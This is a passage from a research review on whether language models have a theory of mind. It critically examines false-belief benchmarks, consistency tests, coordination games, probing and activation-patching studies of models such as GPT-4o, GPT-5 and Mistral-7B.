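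The failures in the first column are harder to interpret. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase, and the question is where Adu will look for it when he gets back. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, but the expected answer is the suitcase, since he can see the flower there when he comes in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find this easy because they picture the room, which a language model may struggle to do.

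But they did not test people on the story, and "the chest" may be a defensible answer. Adu might go straight to where he left the flower and notice it on the suitcase only on the way. The labelled-container story is clearer, because Anna is looking directly at the container when she reads the label. The models failed the stories in which someone has to notice an object across a room, and without human data I trust the answer key least on those stories.

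In the summary of its reasoning, Claude also calls the flower story "a classic false belief task", so it may have recognised a familiar kind of test and given the usual answer. de Haan and colleagues doubt that recognition explains the results in general, because the same models did well on very different tests, including stories about sarcasm, white lies and double bluffs. Recognition could still explain some of the mistakes.

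### More reliable, or better at understanding beliefs?

de Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find some of the time, and does not give them a new way to think about minds. Their best evidence is the difference between Claude's scores with reasoning on and off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, writes "nike shoes" on it and then reads the label. With reasoning off, Claude answered that he believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

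The correction suggests that Claude could work out what Jake believed. But Claude began its reply with "You're right to question this!", so it may have taken the question as a hint that its first answer was wrong, much as the horse Clever Hans took cues from his questioners. With only two plausible answers, Claude could have reached the right one from that hint alone.

The researchers propose a more direct test, which is to give a model without reasoning training many attempts at each question and see whether it ever gets the right answer. This works well in mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare. But on a two-choice question, a model that guesses at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵), so the test would need questions with many possible answers.

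Greater reliability also doesn't tell us what the model is doing reliably. A model might apply a behaviour rule more carefully, or become more consistent in assuming that characters are mistaken. The second possibility fits some results that de Haan and colleagues take from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, who tested older reasoning models on a reworded version of ToMi:

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
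|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning made OpenAI's o3-mini nearly perfect on false-belief stories but much worse on the controls, so its average didn't change. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement. The larger o1 model, by contrast, did somewhat better on true-belief stories with more reasoning (49% compared with 37%).

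### Choosing from a list of answers

Removing the answer options from a question also shouldn't change the right answer. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed them from Hi-ToM, which normally offers 15 options. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning off.

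The researchers call the cause "option matching". When given the answer options, the reasoning models often looked for one they could justify instead of working out the answer from the story. This shortcut lowered their scores on Hi-ToM, so it explains their failures better than their successes. It may inflate scores on other tests, where the questions are more open and the options point the model towards the expected answer.

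Reasoning models had no consistent advantage in this study. They scored higher than the corresponding models without reasoning on ToMBench, a broad test of social understanding, but lower on ToMATO, and their results on Hi-ToM were mixed. More reasoning effort even seemed to lower scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on Hi-ToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest.

A limit on output length may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues capped the output at 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) wherever a model allowed it. That is about 8,200 characters, at roughly four characters per token, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. In some of these cases, the model may have run out of space before answering. Removing 15 options would give it less to discuss and leave more room for an answer. Rerunning the experiment with a much higher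 limit would show how much of the effect comes from option matching.

### When the test becomes training data

Some scores may also have been raised by contamination, the presence of test data in a model's training data. Shapira and colleagues noticed that models tended to do best on the oldest datasets, which may be easier but have also had more time to end up in training data. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4 was trained on some test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests.

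Exposure doesn't guarantee a good score. One of the datasets that Shapira and colleagues used, about verbs such as "know" and "think", is part of BIG-bench. GPT-4 got 43% on it, when always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. (OpenAI's admission doesn't establish that GPT-4 had seen those particular questions.)

New stories, like those de Haan and colleagues wrote, can still follow an old pattern. An earlier version of the paper, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), compares a story about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" with one about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The two stories share few content words but match almost phrase by phrase, so a model that had learned the pattern from one could apply it to the other.

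Papers about altered stories also explain why the answers change, so a model could learn from them that a character who finds a transparent container knows what is in it. This rule holds in most situations, and a model that has learned it will correctly answer questions about new stories with transparent containers, whether or not it represents what the character believes.

Researchers can test for this by adding a second change that cancels the first. Suppose Tom moves Maya's letter to the clear plastic bag, but the power is out and the room is completely dark when she comes home. She can't see the bag, so she will go to the drawer. A model that has learned only that transparent containers reverse the answer will still predict that she goes to the bag.

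## Testing whether predictions and explanations agree

Researchers can alter a story to test whether one prediction changes when it should. They can also ask the model several questions about the same person and check whether a single account of her mind is consistent with all the answers.

The theory-like definition of theory of mind requires a system to use one causal model both to predict behaviour and to explain it. Such a system's prediction of where Maya will look should be consistent with the beliefs it infers when told where she looked. A system that relies on a collection of shortcuts may give inconsistent answers, because a word pattern that leads it to the right prediction may not lead it to the matching explanation.

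*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two imaginary worlds, each simple enough to ask about every possible case.

### Fruit and films

In the first world, Jason stands in one corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The model has to predict which container he will open.

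There are nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents:

9 × 3 × 9 = 243

Jason acts on what he believes, so the actual contents should make no difference, and the 243 questions contain only 27 distinct problems. In 23 of them, he should open the nearby box. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. A system that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time.

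The second world is a film festival in a country whose language the character doesn't speak. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours and is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. Every case in the first world has a counterpart here, with the earlier film replacing the box and the later film replacing the basket.

Muchovej and colleagues use these worlds to test for three features that they consider essential to any theory of mind:

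- **Coherence:** the system predicts actions by combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way.
- **Abstractness:** it applies the same principles to situations that look different but have the same structure.
- **Consistency:** the mental states it infers from an action are ones from which it would have predicted that action.

A system could have the last two features and still be wrong about people. If it inferred that a woman who went to a romance must like action films, it would be consistent as long as it also predicted that people who like action films go to romances.

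The researchers tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024. They compared the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" with the answers of several simple programs. One program combined beliefs, desires and costs as people seem to, and the others left out one or more of these. GPT-4o's probabilities matched the full program best in both worlds, which suggests coherence. But the match was weaker for films, where the second-best match was a program that left out beliefs.

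To test abstractness, they checked how well GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers about films. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
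| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The apparent partial success on beliefs could come from a shortcut. The belief questions stated what was really in the containers or what the films really were. A system that repeated those facts as the character's beliefs would give matching answers in both worlds.

### Turning predictions into explanations

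Bayes' rule shows which explanations a system should give if it is consistent with its own predictions. For desires, it says that

P(desire | action, beliefs) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desire) × P(desire)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose Jason believes the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, and he walks to the basket. The predictions in the table are invented, and the three desires are assumed to be equally likely beforehand.

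| What Jason likes | Predicted chance that he opens the basket | Expected probability of this desire once he has |
|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only oranges | 0.05 | 0.05 |

(The two columns match because the predictions happen to add up to 1.) A consistent system should now answer that Jason probably likes only apples. Here is an invented example of an inconsistent pair of answers:

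- If Jason likes both fruits, he will open the box.
- Jason opened the basket, so he probably likes both fruits.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's inferences with the inferences that follow from its predictions by Bayes' rule. In a more lenient test, they put each inferred belief or desire back into the original question and checked whether GPT-4o then predicted the action it had just explained. The second answer above fails this test, because if Jason likes both fruits, he should open the box. GPT-4o fell well short of what the researchers expected on both tests, in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", which is a stronger claim than saying they often disagree.

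### Would a good model of minds pass?

The two worlds differ despite the one-to-one mapping between them. Walking 50 steps takes under a minute, but waiting for the later film takes another 85 minutes. Someone who prefers apples and romances might cross a room for an apple but watch an action film rather than wait for a romance. Mixed cases also differ, because Jason can take only an apple from a mixed basket, but nobody can watch only the action half of an action-romance. A system with an excellent model of people could therefore give different answers in the two worlds.

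Those differences can't explain inconsistency within one world, but the consistency tests also have a problem. For five of the nine combinations of beliefs, Jason has no good reason to walk to the basket, whatever he likes. For example, if he thinks both containers hold only apples, he should always open the box. The researchers' count of the questions about desires (9 × 9 × 2) seems to include these cases. If so, a system that followed the full program perfectly would have no valid answer to 5 in every 18 of these questions, and the highest possible score on the lenient test would be 72%.

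The comparison based on Bayes' rule can handle such cases in principle, but it then depends on the ratio of tiny probabilities. If GPT-4o gives the basket a 0.1% chance when Jason likes apples and 0.3% when he likes oranges, the rule makes oranges three times as likely, though few people would expect a difference that small to mean anything.

People might also be inconsistent. Muchovej and colleagues avoided using human answers as the standard because a language model could have a theory of mind unlike ours. That is a good reason not to require human answers, but it leaves open how consistent a system with a theory of mind would be in practice. If people scored only a little better than GPT-4o, the model's failure would be weak evidence that it lacks a single causal model.

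The low correlation for desires and the failures within each world still make it unlikely that this version of GPT-4o answered all the questions from one causal model. But it could have represented Jason's beliefs and used them to predict his actions without being able to reason backwards from his actions. The questions about actions also stated his beliefs, so they didn't test whether GPT-4o could work out what someone believes from what they have seen.

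The researchers expected other language models to perform similarly, but nobody appears to have published a replication with a newer one. Related evidence suggests newer models might do better. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models could act strategically on what they and others knew, not just describe it. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while newer ones matched people at modelling what others knew. Even the best models failed to model their own knowledge unless they could write out their reasoning first.

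### Buying mouldy crisps

A simpler check is to ask a model what someone believes and then what she will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and all approved by three human checkers. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

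An updated version of the paper covers 21 models, including GPT-5. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 must have answered the first question correctly and the second incorrectly in at least 34% of the stories (98.5 − 64.4). In those stories, its answer about what the character knew evidently didn't determine its prediction.

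In most of the wrong predictions, characters act as if they knew what the reader knows. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control rather than offer to help carry the toolbox. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step didn't help here, because its reasoning started from the danger of the snake and left out the fact that the neighbour couldn't see it.

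The researchers then reminded models of their own answers about awareness before asking them to predict behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. So these models could often connect what a person knows to what she will do, but they didn't reliably do so without the reminder. Wagner and colleagues describe the step the reminder helped with as deciding whether to think about someone's mind at all.

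The near-perfect scores on awareness are weak evidence of understanding, because the main character is unaware in every story and the right answer to the first question is therefore always "no". Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on this question, higher than the reasoning model o3-mini, but only 22.1% on behaviour. It may have tended to answer "no" regardless of the story. The same regularity could help explain why the small models that Soubki and Rambow trained did so well on this benchmark. Adding stories in which the mould is visible through a clear lid would reverse the correct answers and show which models track what Mary can see.

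The question about reasonableness is also ambiguous. Buying mouldy crisps is reasonable for someone who doesn't know about the mould, but a model might instead answer whether buying them was a good idea given the facts. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent than models across the three questions, so the wording can't fully explain the models' inconsistency. The question about behaviour doesn't have this ambiguity, so I would give its results more weight.

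### Choosing the same word

Coordination games require a player to use what the other player knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model the same four words and told them to choose the same word without communicating. To succeed, they had to find a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it.

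In one game, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. The words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows the other's profession:

| Who knows | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither player | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

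Each player also knows what the other knows. The four words stay the same in all three conditions, so a system that relied only on associations between words and professions couldn't succeed in every one.

The researchers tested 14 models in 1,260 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly 100% of the time in the first two conditions. Most other models did so only about 20–30% of the time when one player lacked information, usually because the player who knew more didn't allow for the other's ignorance. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

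In many failed games, the models correctly described what both players knew in their written reasoning but still chose different words. SimpleToM found a similar gap between stating what someone knows and using that information.

Some features of the study limit what we can conclude from Gemini's success. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. Having written the scenarios, it may have found the intended word associations unusually easy. There were only ten scenarios, and two of them, both about a tailor and a surgeon, used almost the same words. The researchers did not test people. The expected answer when neither player knows the other's profession is also debatable, because "stitches" is related to both "fabric" and "scalpel" and so could stand out even to someone who looked only at the list.

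### An opponent whose beliefs researchers know

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play hide-and-seek against programs rather than people, whose beliefs can't be looked up. In each round, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The more sophisticated programs keep an explicit estimate of what the model will do next, which the researchers treat as the opponent's belief.

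OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimated this belief from the history of earlier rounds. Its mean squared error was 0.027, a typical error of about 16 percentage points. Ignoring the history and always answering 50% would have been more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.013, or about 11 points.

In a separate set of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 picked the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the correct belief. Shuffled beliefs led to worse choices than correct ones, so the improvement depended on the belief being correct, not just on having another number in the prompt.

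GPT-4 had a similar weakness in the stories about transparent containers. It could use a belief that the story stated, but often failed to infer the belief when the story didn't state it. SimpleToM shows a different weakness. The models it tested could state what a person knew but often didn't use that information.

Using a supplied belief doesn't require a model of minds, however. A player can go right whenever the seeker expects it to go left, because the seeker will probably go left. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this could be enough. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches. GPT-5.4 wasn't told what kind of opponent it was facing, and the history may have contained little information about the opponent's belief, which could partly explain its poor estimates. But a predictor that the researchers trained on the task did better from the same history, so GPT-5.4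 failed to use at least some of the available information.

Winning is also weak evidence that a player has estimated the opponent's beliefs accurately. A player who thinks the opponent is 51% likely to go left makes the same move as one who thinks it is 99% likely. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on records of earlier games. After training, one version played better in both roles, but its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than a constant answer of 50%.

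Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, report more successful play by GPT-5. In their "inspection game", an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 and 67 people played the employee against a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as the people. In rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents that reasoned to different depths and outperformed the human participants.

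However, another of their results supports Xie and colleagues' warning. Asking models to predict the employer's choice before acting raised DeepSeek's average payoff from 18.0 to 25.1, even though its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more, though its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the benefit may have come from changing how often the models switched.

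Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the players' choices and found signs that language models reason about their opponents. This is better evidence than the payoffs alone, because different ways of learning produce different sequences of choices. But Xie and colleagues point out that a formula can fit a system's choices without describing how the system computes them.

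### Planning what someone will believe

A system with a causal model of beliefs should also be able to use it to produce a particular belief in someone. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room. To achieve these goals, the models moved people and objects between rooms, which controlled what each character saw.

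GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the 600 goals and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. The participants used a click-and-drag display instead of text, and the researchers had excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks.

Every task also had a question-and-answer version. The researchers generated a story in which the goal came true and asked the model about the resulting facts and beliefs. We might expect a model that fails these questions to fail at producing the same beliefs. For the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5's results were:

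| | Achieved the goal | Didn't achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all the questions correctly | 276 | 62 |
| Made a mistake | 74 | 28 |

GPT-5 achieved 82% of the goals when it had answered the questions correctly and 73% when it hadn't, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions. The link was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which achieved 52% of the goals when it had answered correctly and 31% when it hadn't.

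Slater and colleagues also found that the models' success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did. They suggest that models may rely more on associations between words. For GPT-5, the evidence from false-belief tasks is weak. Its success rate had a variance of 0.0017 across the five settings, and with 88 tasks in each, chance alone could produce up to about 0.0018.

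The weak link between GPT-5's answers and actions could mean that it uses separate methods for answering and planning, but the two versions of a task may also differ in difficulty. The story in the questions shows only one way to bring about a belief, while a model acting for itself can choose a simpler one. It would be better to ask GPT-5 about the beliefs its own moves produced, so that its plan and its answers concerned the same events.

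## Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's answers and actions are only indirect evidence of how it reached them, so some researchers study the computation itself. A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Anyone who has the model's parameters can read these numbers, or change them and see how that affects the output. Reading the activations can show only that they contain certain information, so researchers must change them to test whether the model uses it.

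### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. To build one for Maya, they would run a model on many stories, save the activations at the end of each, and label each story with what Maya believes. A simple probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(Maya believes "drawer") = σ(w · x + b)

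Here x is the list of activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on new stories.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use Maya's belief. For example, the activations of a model that always answers with the letter's real location may still record that Maya was away and that the letter started in the drawer. A probe could compute her belief from those two facts. The probe may also be responding to a surface cue. If every false-belief story contains the phrase "while she is away", a probe that detects the phrase will seem to detect false beliefs.

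A powerful probe can also learn the right labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Suppose a probe sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could memorise that "walk" is a verb without detecting the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's control task replaces the real categories with random ones, always giving the same word the same category. The model had no reason to learn these categories, so a probe that predicts them has probably memorised them. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

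selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Consider a hypothetical probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 60% has a selectivity of 35 points, so its result is much better evidence.

Selectivity can mislead, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random categories, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the word, so a probe may easily recover a random category assigned to that word.

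Random labels also wouldn't expose a probe that detects "while she is away", because the phrase predicts the real labels but not the random ones. Researchers need a control built around the cue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from another subject, in which the researchers suspected that their probes were detecting how far a model had got in its written reasoning. They shuffled the labels among activations from the same point in the reasoning, so position remained as useful for predicting the labels as before, but nothing else did. All 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For Maya, researchers could shuffle the belief labels among stories that share a phrase. If a probe did no better on the real labels, there would be no evidence that it detects more than the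 phrase.

### Decoding what Noor believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes to look for beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small open model. They used stories from BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher, then trained one probe to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether Noor would believe it.

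| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers trained a separate probe for each attention head, a component that moves information from one part of a text to another. Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a few in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Picking the best of many heads on a single split of the data favours those that scored well by chance. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 random splits, the best head averaged 78.3% for Noor's belief, compared with 97.8% for the truth.

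This design rules out the simplest cues, because Noor believes half the statements when she sees the swap and half when she doesn't, and she believes half the statements about each kind of milk. If a head recorded only whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names, each in its own direction, a simple probe could get at most three of the four rows right. It would then be right about every statement in one kind of story and half the statements in the other. The best head's scores were much more even, at 80.7% when the character saw the change and 76.2% when she didn't, so the head seems to have combined the two facts.

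However, it may have combined them in a shallow way. It could fill in the last column of the table just by combining "does not see" with the milk that the story mentions first. Zhu and colleagues compared their probes with guessing and with a 75% threshold, but did not control for such combinations. Stories in which Noor "does not miss" the swap, or smells the almond milk later, would be a useful control.

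### Steering Mistral's answers

Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations. At each of 16 heads, they added a push in a chosen direction θ:

new activations = old activations + α × s × θ

Here s is how much the activations normally vary in that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. They tried several directions and asked Mistral what characters like Noor believed. A pair of stories counts as solved if the model answers both correctly.

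| Direction of the push | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| The character believes the statement | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| The statement is false | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| The character believes it and it is false | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The third row shows that finding information in a model doesn't establish that the model uses it. The probe for Noor's belief worked fairly well, but pushing in its direction had no more effect than pushing in a random one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger representation of reality may have overwhelmed its representation of the belief. The last row uses a joint direction, from a probe they trained to distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief. Pushing in that direction nearly doubled the share of pairs that Mistral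 solved.

But the joint direction represents the character being mistaken, and the researchers applied it to every story, including those where she saw what happened. This could have made Mistral more inclined to assume she was mistaken. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 fits this explanation, though Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the fall to answers in an invalid format.

A bias with no sensitivity to what the character saw could not have raised the number of solved pairs by itself, because it would improve one answer in each pair only by spoiling the other. But a bias could raise the number if Mistral was already sensitive and leaned too far towards reality. Suppose these are its log odds for "oat milk", where positive numbers favour oat milk:

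| | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| After adding 2 to both | −2 | +1 | 3 |

Before the push, Mistral would answer "almond milk" in both versions and get one right. After it, Mistral would get both right, although the effect of what Noor saw hadn't changed. The rise to 0.58 therefore supports the view that Mistral had usable information about what characters saw. To find out whether the push improved its reasoning, researchers would have to check whether the gap widened.

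The results for DeepSeek-7B, another small model, look even more like a bias. The same kind of push raised its score from 0.47 to 0.74 when the character missed the change and lowered it from 0.73 to 0.63 when she saw it. The share of solved pairs rose only from 0.37 to 0.38.

Some of Mistral's answers were marked wrong even though it had written the right belief, because it chose the wrong letter. Zhu and colleagues list 33 answers that the push corrected, and at least three of them had this mistake before the push. In one question, a cat crushes some tomatoes while Juan is away. Mistral chose option b, that Juan thinks they are crushed, but wrote that he believes they are "ripe and perfect".

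The same direction also worked on other questions. Pushing Mistral along it raised the model's score on predicting what mistaken characters would do from 0.30 to 0.40. On false-belief questions from ToMi, which has quite different stories, the score rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. The score across all ToMi questions rose by only 1.9 points, as one would expect if the push helped on false-belief stories and had little effect or did some harm on the others. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge didn't change, so the push didn't make Mistral better or worse at everything.

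### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Steering shows that a direction matters but gives little information about how the model gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace each step. They revised the study in 2026 and mostly examined Llama-3-70B, a much larger open model, using stories like this one:

*Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee.*

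The model has to output what Bob or Carla believes is in a container. If the character has no way of knowing, the right answer is "unknown".

Their main method was activation patching, which means running a model on two texts and copying some activations from one run into the other. To learn what the copied activations represent, they used causal abstraction. They wrote a simple program that might describe how the model reaches its answer, made the same swap in the program and the model, and checked whether both gave the same answer. The share of cases in which the program and the model agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

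In their program, each character, container and drink gets a label for its order of appearance:

| Order | Character | Container | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bob | bottle | beer |
| Second | Carla | cup | coffee |

The model doesn't know which question will follow, so it is useful to store the labels where it can find them later. At the word "coffee", it records that this drink goes with the second character and the second container. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The program then takes two steps:

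1. **Binding lookback:** it takes the labels for Carla and the cup, finds the place in the story where both occur together, and retrieves the label "second drink".
2. **Answer lookback:** it uses that label to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

### Why the answer "beer" matters

The most informative experiment patches the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea, but the question stays the same. Without patching, the model answers "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second.

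If the copied activations contain the word the model is about to output, the original run should produce "tea". This happened in all 80 cases when the researchers patched layers after 56. But when they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model produced "beer".

Beer is the wrong answer for Carla in the original story, and it doesn't appear in the second story. Copying an answer from the second story could only have produced "tea", and copying nothing relevant would have left the answer as "coffee". The researchers' program predicts "beer" because the activations from the second run contain the label "first drink", which refers to beer in the original story.

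The patch might merely have disrupted "coffee", leaving the model to name the only other drink in the story. The answer "tea" from later layers doesn't rule this out, but another experiment makes it less likely. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks, where a disrupted model would have had two other drinks to choose from.

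Other patches tested the earlier step. Between layers 33 and 38, replacing the activations at the two drinks with those from a story told in the opposite order also changed "coffee" to "beer". The researchers then swapped the labels at the characters and containers. Their program predicted that this would change the answer only if they held the activations at the drinks fixed, since otherwise both copies of each label would change together and still match. The model behaved as predicted, and the effect appeared between layers 20 and 34. This result adds support for the program because it is harder to predict when a change will have no effect than to predict that some change will matter.

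### When one character can see another

In another version of these stories, the text adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third step for such cases, the visibility lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses it to retrieve information about the person Bob can see.

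The researchers copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying only the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23. Copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they copied both. The researchers expected this result if the model keeps one copy of the label in each place and the two copies have to match.

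Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves Carla's ordering label, but they call this speculation, and stories with two characters can't show whether it is right. When they tried three characters, none of the three models they had studied could reliably answer questions about who had seen whom, though all three could handle three-character stories in which no one saw the others' actions.

### Is this a systematic way to track beliefs?

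Prakash and colleagues say that their findings are strong evidence for "a systematic solution to belief tracking". "Systematic" is reasonable if it means that the model's procedure works for new combinations of names, containers and drinks. A memorised answer or a simple association between Carla and coffee would not have produced "beer".

The claim that the model tracks beliefs needs more support. In the stories as the researchers describe them, each character fills a different container and nobody changes its contents afterwards. Each character therefore has a correct belief or none, and nobody has a false belief like Maya's about the letter. The first two lookbacks would give the same answer if the question were "What did Carla put in the cup?", so they don't show that the model treats the answer as a belief.

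The prompt also makes the task easier by stating that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" otherwise. The stories state who can see whom, so the model never has to infer that somebody standing in a doorway can see the table. GPT-4 often failed to make this kind of inference in stories about transparent containers.

Each experiment used only 80 pairs of stories, chosen from those the model answered correctly. If all 80 succeed, that is enough to rule out luck, because a true success rate below 96% would produce that result less than one time in 20. But the stories came from a few templates, so the results may not hold for stories worded differently. Using only correctly answered stories makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it leaves out how the model fails. Many other models also did badly on the task. Gemma-3-27B,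 for example, scored 53% without the visibility sentences and 39% with them.

The lookbacks may well be part of a general ability to remember what goes with what. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes language models using similar labels to track which object is in which box, even after two boxes swap contents, a task that doesn't involve anyone's mind. Prakash and colleagues present their own work as a contribution to research on this "variable binding", and call the lookback a pervasive mechanism for reasoning about a text.

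Labels based on order are easy to use when there are only two characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) investigates how this method breaks down as more groups of items appear, and proposes two alternatives that models may use. In one, the model finds the right group by the queried word instead of by the group's position. Fully explaining how models remember who did what in a long story will probably require more than order labels.

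### From drinks to false beliefs

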